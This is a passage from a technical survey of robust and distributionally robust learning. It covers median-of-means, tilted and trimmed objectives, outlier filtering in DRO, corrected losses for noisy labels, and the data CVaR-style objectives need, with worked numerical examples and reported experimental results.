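3. If the blocks are independent, the probability of this is at most $e^{-k/8}$.

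A failure probability of 0.001 requires 56 blocks. With 1,000 examples, the error is then below $0.5\sigma$, whereas Chebyshev's inequality applied directly to the sample mean gives a bound of $\sigma$.

Outliers can move the median-of-means estimate arbitrarily far only if they corrupt at least half the blocks. With five blocks, two outliers cannot push the median outside the range of the clean blocks' averages, but three can if they fall in different blocks. Using more blocks protects against more outliers but makes each block smaller, which can introduce bias. Suppose again that 10% of cases are genuinely hard. In blocks of two, 81% of blocks contain no hard case, so A's score converges to 1.0 as the number of blocks grows. In blocks of 100, the typical block has ten hard cases, and the score converges to 2.0, the expected risk. Median-of-means therefore still targets the expected risk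 if the block size grows with the sample, but with small fixed blocks it can target a different quantity.

Mathieu and Minsker replace the median with a smoother robust centre. With one example per block, their estimator resembles the robust mean from the first section, and with large blocks it resembles median-of-means. The 2019 preprint of the same paper gives a training algorithm:

1. Compute the current model's average loss in each block, and find the robust centre of these averages.
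2. Ignore the blocks whose average is too far from the centre, in either direction.
3. Take a gradient step on the average loss over the other blocks, and return to step 1.

The objective is not convex, so training may find only a local minimum. Reshuffling the examples into new blocks during training gave better results in the experiments.

For linear and logistic regression with $d$ parameters, $N$ clean examples and $O$ outliers from an adaptive adversary, their bound on the excess risk is of order

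$$\frac{d}{N} + \frac{s}{N^{3/4}} + \left(\frac{O}{N}\right)^{3/4},$$

with probability at least $1 - e^{-s}$ for a suitable range of $s$. At one outlier per 100 clean examples, the last term is 0.032. A second stage, which minimises the risk again within a small neighbourhood of the first solution, reduces that term to $O/N$, or 0.01. The learner must know an upper bound on the proportion of outliers. For regression the noise must also have a finite eighth moment, so the tails cannot be arbitrarily heavy.

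### Negative tilt and inverted certainty equivalents

Trimming either keeps a loss or drops it, whereas a tilt with negative $t$ reduces a loss's weight gradually, multiplying it by $e^{-|t|}$ for every extra unit of loss. At $t = -1$, the tilted risk is about 1.11 for A and 2.2 for B. A's loss of 11 has about five millionths of the total weight, so replacing it with 1,100 would barely change the tilted risk. In general, $m$ planted losses among $n$ can raise the tilted risk of a fixed model by at most $\frac{1}{|t|}\log\frac{n}{n-m}$ above its value on the other examples.

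However, a strong negative tilt can favour a model that fits only a few examples. Suppose a model C has a loss of 0 on two examples and 10 on the other eight. At $t = -1$, C scores 1.61, which is still worse than A's score. At $t = -5$, C scores 0.32, which is better than A's 1.02. If an adversary planted the two examples that C fits, the adversary has determined which model is selected.

For point estimation, Li and colleagues show that a suitable negative $t$ approximately recovers the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Their proof that tilting preserves strong convexity covers only positive $t$. The curvature of the tilted objective includes $t$ times a weighted variance of the individual gradients, and a negative $t$ makes this term negative, so the objective can have several local minima. However, the curvature has an upper bound that does not grow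 as $t$ becomes more negative, so a strong negative tilt does not force gradient descent to take smaller steps. A fixed negative $t$ changes the target from the expected risk to something else, but if $t$ approaches zero as the sample grows, the target is again the expected risk.

Lee and colleagues put trimming and negative tilt in one family by inverting the optimised certainty equivalents. We change the sign of every loss, apply the original criterion, and change the sign of the result, which gives

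$$\max_{\lambda}\left\{\lambda - \mathbb{E}\,\varphi(\lambda - \ell(h; Z))\right\}.$$

Inverted CVaR at fraction $a$ averages the smallest fraction $a$ of the losses, and inverting a positive tilt gives a negative tilt.

A criterion's robustness can be measured by how fast it changes when we mix in a tiny fraction of examples with loss $x$. For the mean, this rate is $x$ minus the expected risk, so it grows without limit as $x$ grows. For a tilted risk with negative tilt $t$, the rate is at most $1/|t|$. For inverted CVaR, the rate also has an upper bound that does not depend on $x$.

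The inverted mean-variance criterion, the mean minus $c$ times the variance, also has an upper bound but no lower bound, so a planted outlier can make a model look arbitrarily good. At $c = 0.1$, model A scores 1.1. If its loss of 11 becomes 101, its mean rises to 11 and its variance to 900, and its score falls to $-79$.

### The same losses, opposite choices

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Choice |
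|---|---|---|---|
| Largest loss dropped | 1.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Median-of-means, five blocks | 1.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Tilt, $t = -1$ | 1.11 | 2.2 | A |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.2 | A |
| Chi-square DRO, $\rho = 1/8$ | 3.5 | 2.2 | B |
| CVaR at fraction 0.2 | 6.0 | 2.2 | B |
| Tilt, $t = 1$ | 8.70 | 2.2 | B |

Anyone who wants a small expected risk should choose A, whether or not the 11 is genuine. The conflict arises for a designer who wants to protect a minority but also suspects errors in the data.

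More data would not settle whether the large losses come from real cases or corrupted records, because a condition that 10% of patients have and a faulty device that produced 10% of the records can lead to exactly the same distribution of data.

The designer can still compare how bad the two mistakes would be. Suppose the target is the CVaR of the clean losses at fraction 0.2. If the hard cases are genuine, choosing A gives 6.0 instead of 2.2, which is 3.8 worse. If they are errors, choosing B gives 2.2 instead of 1.0, which is 1.2 worse. A designer willing to average over the two possibilities should choose B if the probability that the cases are genuine is above 24%. The designer has to estimate that probability from information other than the losses, for example by repeating some measurements or asking a second doctor to label the suspicious scans.

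### Corruption before training, shift after it

Blanchet and colleagues explain the opposite choices by the order of moves. In DRO the opponent moves after the learner, which can only prepare for the worst. In robust statistics the opponent corrupts the data first. The learner sees the result and can try to undo the damage, which leads to an optimistic objective:

$$\min_{h \in H}\; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{R}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim Q}\,\ell(h; Z).$$

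Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of distributions that the clean data might have had.

The same set can serve both purposes. Across all reweightings of the ten examples in which no weight exceeds one ninth, model A's largest expected loss is 2.11, its CVaR at fraction 0.9, and its smallest is 1.0, its trimmed mean. The computations differ more, because the minimum, unlike the maximum, generally isn't convex. Some classical estimators also fit this optimistic form. Blanchet and colleagues cite work by Jiang and Xie that recovers the sample median from squared errors by choosing a suitable set of weights, although those weights need not sum to 1.

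A designer can tell the two problems apart partly by when they arise. A typing error corrupts the data before training, whereas a new scanner changes the data after it. A hospital can easily have both problems, and it then needs protection against a shift away from a clean distribution that it has never observed.

### Filtering outliers before taking the worst case

Hashimoto and colleagues had asked whether a method could protect unknown groups and still withstand outliers. In response, *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) combines trimming with DRO. For each batch, the learner sorts the losses, discards the largest fraction $\varepsilon$ of them and takes a gradient step on the DRO objective for the rest.

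Suppose a model has seven losses of 1, two of 5 from a real minority and one of 11 from a typing error. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the method drops the 11, and the worst two remaining losses average 5.0. Model B, at 2.2, is still preferable, so the method still protects the minority. But if the typing error causes one of the 5s and a minority case causes the 11, the method drops the minority case.

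Zhai and colleagues first tested whether outliers caused DRO's poor results on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. DRO was less accurate than ERM there, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They trained a model with ERM, removed the 200 training examples with the largest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. DRO then became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, ERM got slightly worse and DRO got much worse. The label flipping is stronger evidence than the removal, because some of the 1,000 removed examples may have been genuine hard cases.

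The table gives the worst-group test accuracy in per cent:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with filter | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| Chi-square DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Chi-square DRO with filter | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

The gain for chi-square DRO on CelebA is well within the margin of error, and the method's average accuracy fell from 83.9% to 82.2%, compared with 95.0% for ERM. On COMPAS, the filtered methods beat ERM by less than half a point. The filter also made training steadier. On CelebA, the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy between passes through the data fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points, though ERM's was only 0.7.

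The method needs no group labels for training, but Zhai and colleagues used them on the validation data to select the final model and tune the tail fraction and $\varepsilon$. They tried several ways of selecting models without group labels and found none satisfactory.

$\varepsilon$ also has to be chosen carefully. In one set of runs on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was highest at $\varepsilon = 0.005$, which they take as a guess at the dataset's real noise level. The smallest of the 16 groups makes up only about 0.8% of the data, so a filter set at 1%, as in their stability experiment, could in principle discard all of it.

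Their theory assumes Huber contamination and losses with bounded moments. Up to constants, the gap to the best possible CVaR on clean data is then as small as any method can guarantee. This result concerns the exact minimiser of the objective, which the training algorithm may not find. They also bound the worst group's risk by the larger of two quantities, three times the filtered CVaR and

$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

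where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the second quantity is about $3\sigma$, so a few outliers can leave the guarantee quite weak.

*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds a similar filter to a method that averages over possible distributions instead of taking the worst one, because that method also tends to overemphasise outliers.

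### Wasserstein balls with outliers

Outliers cause a different problem for Wasserstein DRO. If 1% of the records lie 1,000 units from where they should be, they add about $0.01 \times 1{,}000 = 10$ to the Wasserstein distance between the recorded data and the clean distribution. The ball around the recorded data then needs a radius of about 10 to contain the clean distribution, which makes the objective far too cautious.

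*Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2021) proposes a distance that first removes a fraction $\varepsilon$ of outlying probability and then measures the transport cost of the rest. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023) builds the ambiguity set from this distance. With this distance alone, the opponent could move a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the probability arbitrarily far, so the paper also requires the distributions in the set to have bounded variance.

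If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction and the best model's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the excess risk is of order

$$L\left(\rho + \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\rho$ is the Wasserstein radius and $d$ the dimension of the data. At $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the second term is $0.32L$, however far away the outliers are. No method can improve on this order in general. If the best model's loss depends on only $k$ linear combinations of the variables, as in linear regression with $k = 1$, then $k$ replaces $d$.

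They tested the method on linear regression in ten dimensions. They shifted every answer slightly and corrupted 10% of the examples by multiplying the inputs by 8 and the answers by −64. The excess risk was low when the method was set for 10% or 20% corruption, but not when it was set for none. The test favoured the method, because they designed the corruption so that the excess risk of ordinary Wasserstein DRO grows without limit as the multipliers grow in size. Matching the theoretical bounds requires at least rough values for the size of the small perturbations and for either the outlier fraction or the variance bound.

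Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that as $\rho$ goes to zero this objective becomes a variant of CVaR. It then drops the smallest losses, the opposite of trimming, so only the variance condition can protect against outliers. They argue that a sound method should reduce to ordinary robust learning when there is no shift and to ordinary DRO when there are no outliers.

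Their own approach handles the two stages separately. An adaptive adversary may replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training data, and the test distribution may lie anywhere in a Wasserstein ball around the clean one. For linear models with weights $w$ and a convex loss of slope at most $\zeta$, such as the logistic loss, the worst case over the ball is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,\ell(w; Z) + \rho\,\zeta\,\|w\|,$$

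if only the inputs can shift. Protection against shift has become a penalty on the size of the weights, which puts no extra weight on large losses. The learner still has to minimise an average over clean data that it cannot see. At each step the algorithm needs a weighted average of the inputs, and it computes this with a robust mean estimator that limits the influence of outliers.

The error is of order $\|w^*\|\sigma\zeta\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $w^*$ is the best solution and $\sigma^2$ now bounds the variance of the inputs in every direction. The method needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and makes no assumption about the labels. It does not cover squared error, whose worst case over such a ball is infinite. The penalty protects against small movements of the inputs but not against a change in the share of hard cases, so this method does not resolve the conflict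 between A and B.

### Untrustworthy sources

Corruption can also affect a whole source. Suppose one of 20 hospitals assigns its labels by tossing a coin. Every model has an error rate of 0.5 there, so the best achievable worst-case error, OPT, is at least 0.5. A multi-distribution learner with a tolerance of 0.05 may return a model that is wrong on 55% of cases at each of the other 19 hospitals. An algorithm that shifts its sampling towards the source with the largest loss will also draw much of its data from the hospital with useless labels.

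If the learner knows that at most $m$ of the $k$ sources are untrustworthy, it can use a trimmed objective, which minimises the $(m+1)$-th largest source risk instead of the largest. The minimum is no higher than the best worst-case risk over the honest sources alone, because a model that does well on all of them can do badly on at most $m$ others. The chosen model's risk is therefore within this bound on at least $k - m$ sources. Up to $m$ of those may be dishonest, so the guarantee covers at least $k - 2m$ honest sources. With 20 hospitals, three of them bad, it covers at least 14 of the 17 honest ones, but the other three may be those with the most unusual patients.

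Taking the median of the source averages has the same drawback. If the five blocks in the median-of-means example are five hospitals, A's average losses are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. A has a lower median than B but a higher maximum, and we cannot tell from the averages whether the fifth hospital has unreliable records or different patients.

But a source is easier to investigate than a single record. An independent expert could relabel 100 of the fifth hospital's scans. If the hospital mislabels 30% of its scans, the expert will disagree with about 30 labels, give or take five, which is easy to distinguish from an ordinary error rate of a few per cent.

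## Correcting the loss when the noise process is known

Relabelling a sample of scans also shows how often a hospital's labels are wrong. A learner can use this rate to change the loss so that the labelling errors cancel out on average. It then doesn't have to trim large losses or give them less weight.

### Noise as a random map

A Markov kernel assigns each clean example a probability distribution over the records it might produce. If there are finitely many possible examples, these probabilities form a matrix. *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2018) gives the example of learning to diagnose as well as an expert when only an apprentice's data are available. Here the kernel describes how the apprentice's data depend on the expert's.

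The simplest kernel leaves the inputs (features) unchanged and flips a binary label with probability $\sigma$. A kernel for feature noise might add a random error to a measurement and leave the label unchanged. The flip rate can also depend on the features. Iacovissi, Lu and Williamson (2023), in *Corruptions of Supervised Learning Problems*, illustrate this with data on reoffending that record only rearrests. Suppose the police fail to rearrest 10% of black reoffenders and 20% of white ones, and never rearrest anyone who has not reoffended. If half of each group reoffends, the recorded rates are 45% for black people and 40% for white people.

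Selection is harder to describe this way, because a Markov kernel must turn every clean example into some record, and selection discards some examples. For instance, an archive might keep every easy case but only half of the hard ones. Iacovissi and colleagues show that selection is not a Markov kernel if we define it as a reweighting of the clean distribution, but that it has a Markov form if we define it through a variable that marks which examples entered the sample. They warn against treating the two definitions as interchangeable. The learner can correct for selection by importance weighting, which multiplies each loss by the example's probability under the clean distribution divided by its probability in the archive. Hard cases then get twice the weight of easy ones, but the correction cannot work if the archive contains no hard cases.

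### A corrected loss for flipped labels

For a fixed model and input, write $\ell(y)$ for the loss if the label is $y$ and $\ell(-y)$ for the loss on the other label. We want a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over the flips equals the clean loss, whichever label is true:

$$(1-\sigma)\,\tilde\ell(y) + \sigma\,\tilde\ell(-y) = \ell(y), \qquad (1-\sigma)\,\tilde\ell(-y) + \sigma\,\tilde\ell(y) = \ell(-y).$$

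Multiplying the left equation by $1-\sigma$ and the right one by $\sigma$, and then subtracting, gives

$$\tilde\ell(y) = \frac{(1-\sigma)\,\ell(y) - \sigma\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\sigma}.$$

At a flip rate of 0.2, this is 0.8 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.2 times the loss on the other label, all divided by 0.6. To check it, suppose the true label is $y$. The record shows $y$ with probability 0.8 and $-y$ with probability 0.2, so the expected corrected loss is

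$$\frac{0.8\,[0.8\,\ell(y) - 0.2\,\ell(-y)] + 0.2\,[0.8\,\ell(-y) - 0.2\,\ell(y)]}{0.6} = \frac{0.64 - 0.04}{0.6}\,\ell(y) = \ell(y).$$

For the zero-one loss, the corrected loss is $-1/3$ when the prediction agrees with the recorded label and $4/3$ when it doesn't. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of the clean labels disagrees with 26% of the recorded ones, and its average corrected loss is $0.26 \times \frac{4}{3} - 0.74 \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.10$.

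In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues developed this method for flip rates that may differ between the two labels. Their methods reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. Van Rooyen and Williamson extended it to every kernel whose effect a linear map can undo. For example, if half the labels are missing at random, the learner doubles the loss on the labelled examples and assigns zero loss to the unlabelled ones. *Unified Risk Analysis for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2023) traces the corrected losses for many kinds of incomplete labelling to the same idea.

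Unlike the methods in earlier sections, this one keeps the ordinary average and changes the loss inside it. It still targets the expected risk on clean data, and no adversary picks a worst case.

The correction is valid only for averages. At a flip rate of 0.2, a perfect classifier has a corrected zero-one loss of $4/3$ on the fifth of the examples whose labels were flipped. The CVaR of its corrected losses at fraction 0.2 is therefore $4/3$, although the CVaR of its clean losses is 0. Averages within groups remain correct if the learner knows each group's flip rate, so the learner could in principle combine the correction with Group DRO.

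### The cost of noise near one half

The two possible values of the corrected loss differ by $|\ell(y) - \ell(-y)|/(1-2\sigma)$, and a flip switches from one to the other. For a given clean example, the noise therefore adds a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma(1-\sigma)}{(1-2\sigma)^2}\,\big(\ell(y) - \ell(-y)\big)^2.$$

For the zero-one loss this gives:

| Flip rate | Corrected loss if prediction agrees with record | If it disagrees | Added variance |
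|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.125 | 1.125 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.45 | −4.5 | 5.5 | 24.75 |
| 0.49 | −24.5 | 25.5 | 624.75 |

At a flip rate of 0.2, it takes about 4,400 examples to reduce the noise's contribution to the standard error of the mean to 0.01. It takes 60,000 at a rate of 0.4 and over six million at 0.49. At 0.5, the recorded label is independent of the true one, so no correction exists.

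van Rooyen and Williamson compared bounds on learning from clean and noisy data. By their upper bound, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of $(1-\sigma)^2/(1-2\sigma)^2$, which is 1.78 at a flip rate of 0.2 and 9 at 0.4. By their lower bound, it grows by at least $1/(1-2\sigma)$, or 1.67 and 5, whatever method the learner uses. The upper bound also suggests which labels to buy. If an expert's label costs five times as much as an apprentice's, the apprentice is the better value at a flip rate of 0.2 but not at 0.4.

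### Backward and forward correction

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, applied two corrections to neural networks with any number of classes. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example of class $i$ gets the label $j$. Backward correction computes the loss for every possible label and multiplies this list by the inverse of $T$. With two classes and symmetric flips, this gives the formula above.

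Forward correction changes the predictions instead. It uses $T$ to turn the model's probabilities for the true class into probabilities for the recorded label, then computes the ordinary loss. Suppose the model gives the recorded class a probability of 0.9 and the flip rate is 0.2. The probability of seeing that label is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$, so the logarithmic loss is $-\log 0.74 = 0.30$, compared with $-0.63$ under backward correction.

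Backward correction gives an unbiased estimate of every model's risk. The guarantee for forward correction covers only the best model and requires a network flexible enough to represent the true class probabilities.

The negative values can cause trouble in training. For a score $v$ and a label $y = \pm 1$, the logistic loss is

$$\log\left(e^{v/2} + e^{-v/2}\right) - \frac{yv}{2},$$

and backward correction multiplies the last term by $1/(1-2\sigma)$. The loss stays convex, and van Rooyen and Williamson prove that a broad family of losses has this property. But at a flip rate of 0.2, the loss now falls by about a third for every extra unit of score in favour of the recorded label, and it has no lower limit. A network that can memorise every recorded label can therefore keep reducing its training loss indefinitely. *SIGUA* (2018) describes this overfitting and uses a version of the correction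 that keeps the risk from going below zero.

Forward correction can overfit too. At a flip rate of 0.2, a network that memorises the recorded labels can reduce its training loss to $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$, whereas no model can have an expected loss below 0.50 on new noisy data. *Label Noise* (2023) proposes using such a minimum expected loss as a lower limit on the training loss.

Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections by flipping labels between similar classes, such as from 2 to 7 among handwritten digits (MNIST) or between cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. The test accuracies, in per cent, were:

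| Dataset and flip rate | No correction | Backward, known $T$ | Backward, estimated $T$ | Forward, known $T$ | Forward, estimated $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 97.7 |
| MNIST, 0.6 | 53.0 | 93.0 | 67.4 | 97.3 | 64.9 |
| Film reviews, 0.4 | 71.4 | 83.6 | 82.3 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.6 | 53.6 | 74.3 | 66.7 | 87.6 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.6 | 17.1 | 36.8 | 18.5 | 68.4 | 15.9 |

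At a flip rate of 0.2 on MNIST, the true class is still the most common label for every digit, so a flexible network predicts it without any correction. At 0.6, most labels in the affected classes are wrong. A learner that knows $T$ can still recover the true classes, and with forward correction it does almost as well as on clean data. Backward correction does worse, and Patrini and colleagues suspect that this is because of the matrix inversion or because the corrected loss is harder to optimise.

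### Estimating the noise

To estimate $T$ without clean labels, Patrini and colleagues assume that every class has some "perfect examples", which belong to it with certainty. Any variation in the labels of such examples must come from the noise. The procedure is:

1. Train a network on the noisy labels without correction.
2. For each class, find the example to which the network gives the highest probability of that label.
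3. Use the network's probabilities for this example as the class's row of $T$.
4. Train again with the corrected loss.

If the clearest cat gets probabilities of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", an estimated 30% of cats are labelled "dog". Most experiments used an example at the 97th percentile instead of the highest.

This procedure fails when cats and dogs swap labels 60% of the time. Dogs are then labelled "cat" more often than cats are, so step 2 picks a dog as the perfect cat. No method could avoid this error using the noisy labels alone, because the data would look the same if the class names were exchanged and the flip rate were 40%. The problem probably explains much of the gap between known and estimated $T$ on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, Patrini and colleagues also point to the small number of images per class.

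A small set of clean labels can resolve the ambiguity. The learner can compare clean and noisy labels directly. Alternatively, van Rooyen and Williamson suggest training one model for each of several candidate kernels and keeping the one that best predicts the clean labels.

If labels flip symmetrically at a rate $\sigma$ below one half, the learner does not need to know $\sigma$ when the losses on the two labels always add up to a constant $C$. A model with clean risk $R$ then has a noisy risk of $(1-2\sigma)R + \sigma C$, which ranks models in the same order as $R$. The zero-one loss meets this condition with $C = 1$, but the logistic loss does not.

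### When the estimate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is $\sigma$ and the learner assumes $\sigma_0$. The expected corrected loss is then

$$\frac{(1-\sigma-\sigma_0)\,\ell(y) + (\sigma-\sigma_0)\,\ell(-y)}{1-2\sigma_0}.$$

With a true noise rate of 0.2 and an assumed rate of 0.1, the expected corrected loss is $0.875\,\ell(y) + 0.125\,\ell(-y)$, as if one label in eight were still wrong. With an assumed rate of 0.3, it is $1.25\,\ell(y) - 0.25\,\ell(-y)$, so a larger loss on the false label lowers the objective. With the logistic loss and labels that the inputs determine completely, this objective has no lower bound, even with unlimited data. For backward correction, underestimating the noise rate is therefore safer than overestimating it.

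### Noise that nobody planted

Real labelling errors are a harder test because a single matrix may not describe them. Patrini and colleagues used Clothing1M, which has a million clothing images with noisy labels in 14 classes, plus 50,000 training images with clean labels. They estimated $T$ from images with both kinds of label. A network trained on the noisy images reached 68.9% accuracy without correction, 69.1% with backward correction and 69.8% with forward correction. The same type of network trained only on the 50,000 clean images reached 75.2%.

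Fine-tuning the forward-corrected network on the clean images raised its accuracy to 80.4%, so the noisy images were still useful. But Patrini and colleagues didn't fine-tune the uncorrected network, so we can't tell how much of that accuracy is due to the correction.

One possible reason for the small gains is that some images are harder to label than others. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) still describes it as a common assumption that labelling errors do not depend on the features given the true class. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives formulas for flip rates that depend on the features. If both labels flip at rate $f(x)$ and the losses for the two labels add up to a constant, the learner should multiply the loss by $1/(1-2f(x))$. Blurry scans with a flip rate of 0.4 then get a weight of 5, and clear ones with a rate of 0.1 get 1.25. The noisier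 examples need more weight because the flips shrink the differences in expected loss between models on those examples.

### A typology of corruptions

Iacovissi and colleagues classify kernels by what they change and what the change depends on:

| Recorded quantity | Depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | true label | flips at a fixed rate per class |
| Label | features | labelling by appearance alone |
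| Label | both | missed rearrests |
| Features | true features | sensor noise |
| Features | true label | a style imposed on each class |
| Features | both | adversarial changes to an input |

A joint corruption combines a label row with a feature row. Two of the nine combinations are excluded because everything recorded would depend only on the features or only on the label, leaving seven. A further category contains the kernels that do not split into two such parts. With this category included, the typology is exhaustive in the sense that, for any pair of clean and corrupted distributions, it contains a kernel that maps the clean one to the corrupted one. But several kernels can produce the same corrupted distribution, so the data alone may not be enough to identify the type of corruption.

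The next step is to compare Bayes risks, meaning the smallest expected risk that any model in the class attains. Averaging a loss over corrupted data gives the same result as averaging it over the possible corruptions of each clean example, then over the clean examples. Every corrupted problem is therefore equivalent to a problem on clean data with different functions to minimise.

When labels flip at a rate of 0.2, learning from the noisy labels is equivalent to learning from clean labels with the loss $0.8\,\ell(y) + 0.2\,\ell(-y)$ and the same model class. Feature noise also changes the effective model class. Suppose a classifier predicts "positive" when a measurement exceeds 0, and the sensor adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. At a true value of 0.5, the classifier predicts "positive" with a probability of only 0.69. Whatever threshold it uses, its probability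 of predicting "positive" is a smooth function of the true value instead of a sharp step.

### Why feature noise resists correction

Iacovissi and colleagues reverse a corruption with a "cleaning kernel", which uses Bayes' rule to give the distribution of clean examples given a corrupted one. Unlike the inverse of $T$, it has no negative entries, but it depends on the clean distribution as well as the noise. Suppose 90% of scans of a certain kind truly show a tumour and each label has a 20% chance of being flipped. Then 69% of the scans labelled "no tumour" actually show one. Calculating that figure requires knowing the 90%, which is most of what there is to learn about these scans.

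For label corruption, averaging the loss over the cleaning kernel gives another valid corrected loss, which may need the features as an extra input. Feature corruption creates a more basic problem, because an ordinary loss depends only on the prediction and the label. Suppose a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high and a model predicts fever above 38 degrees. The model predicts fever for readings of 39 and 42, but the true temperatures are 36 and 39, and it would predict fever only for 39. The corrected loss should therefore differ between the two readings even if their labels are the same, but an ordinary loss has to be equal for both. Iacovissi and colleagues give a similar counterexample with a small neural network.

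They therefore propose a weaker goal, generalised corruption-corrected learning. The corrected loss may now depend on the whole model, including its predictions for inputs other than the recorded one. For a record $(\tilde x, \tilde y)$ it is

$$\tilde\ell(h, \tilde x, \tilde y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(h(X), Y) \mid \tilde x, \tilde y\big],$$

where $(X, Y)$ is drawn from the cleaning kernel. For the thermometer, this is just the loss at the reading minus 3 degrees. The goal requires that the best model for the clean problem is also best for the corrected one, which presupposes that a best model exists.

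With random feature noise, the learner would have to average the model's loss over many possible clean inputs for every record, using a distribution that it usually doesn't know. Iacovissi and colleagues do not present the formula as a practical tool. Their counterexample rules out a general correction through an ordinary loss, but a learner can correct the features directly, as with the thermometer.

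## Data and computation needed to learn with these objectives

Minimising a corrected loss still means minimising an ordinary average, so the standard theory of ERM applies. Objectives that change the averaging itself usually need more data, and training on small random batches can minimise the wrong quantity. CVaR at fraction 0.05 has both problems because it averages only the largest 5% of losses. That is 500 examples in a sample of 10,000, and a batch of 32 contains an average of 1.6 of them.

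### How a small tail magnifies sampling error

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 4% of the population. Under the zero-one loss, its expected risk is 0.04 and its CVaR at fraction 0.05 is 0.8, because mistakes make up four fifths of the worst 5%. A random sample of 10,000 contains 400 mistakes, give or take 20, so the sample error rate is 0.04 give or take 0.002, and the sample CVaR is 0.8 give or take 0.04. For losses between 0 and 1, the standard error of a fixed model's CVaR at fraction $a$, estimated from $n$ examples, is at most of order $1/\sqrt{an}$, compared with $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean. By these bounds, guaranteeing a given accuracy can take $1/a$ times as much data for CVaR, or 20 times as much when $a = 0.05$.

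As with ERM, the objective's value on the sample has to approach its value on the population for all models in the class at once. The standard proofs rely on the sample average being a sum of independent terms, each depending on one example. Rank weights break this independence because changing one loss can change the ranks, and so the weights, of many others.

Khim, Leqi and colleagues (2020), in *Uniform Convergence of Rank-weighted Learning*, proved guarantees for a broad class of rank-weighted risks, including CVaR, trimming at both ends, and criteria based on cumulative prospect theory, a model of how people distort probabilities. The proof assumes that the losses are bounded and change at a limited rate with the prediction, and that the sets of examples on which a model's loss is below a threshold have a finite VC dimension. Under these assumptions, a loss's rank in the sample is close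 to its rank in the population for every model in the model class.

If the weight changes gradually with rank, a small error in the rank changes the weight only slightly, and the gap shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$. But CVaR's weight jumps from 0 to $1/a$ at the threshold. For weights with jumps, Khim and colleagues obtain a rate of at best $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap would take 16 times as much data instead of four times as much. They suggest a more refined argument might improve this rate.

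### Treating the threshold as a parameter

For CVaR, the threshold formula avoids the slow rate, because it is an ordinary average once the threshold $\lambda$ is fixed. We can therefore treat the model and $\lambda$ together as one larger model. Lee and colleagues used this idea to bound the gap for every optimised certainty equivalent. If the examples are independent and all losses lie between 0 and $M$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

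$$\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\left(2\,\mathfrak{R}_n + \frac{M\,(2+\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)})}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

for all models at once. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the expected Rademacher average, which measures how closely the losses of some model in the class can match random signs. For standard classes it shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. $\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)$ is the steepest slope of $\varphi$, which is 1 for the mean and $1/a$ for CVaR.

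If $n = 10{,}000$, $M = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and we ignore $\mathfrak{R}_n$, the bound is 0.04 for the mean and 0.78 for CVaR at $a = 0.05$. The CVaR bound is of little use when the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.04 would take $1/a^2 = 400$ times as much data, though the calculation for a fixed classifier suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic.

A small $a$ does less harm if the goal is still low expected risk and CVaR is only the estimator. Lee and colleagues proved that the expected risk of the model that minimises the sample CVaR is then at most the lowest expected risk in the class, plus the usual sampling terms, plus $\frac{1}{2a}$ times the standard deviation of the best model's losses. If the best model has almost no loss on any example, the last term is close to zero and a small $a$ adds little to the bound.

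Minimising CVaR can even select the model with the lower expected risk more reliably than ERM. In an example that Lee and colleagues analyse, one model has a loss of 0.5 on every example. Suppose the other has a loss of 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise. In samples of 100 examples, the second model's mean loss is no higher than the first's about 18% of the time, but its CVaR at one half is no higher than the first's in fewer than one in ten million samples. However, CVaR favours the first model because its losses are steady, so minimising it would almost always select that model even if the second's probability of a loss were 0.45, which would give the second the lower expected risk.

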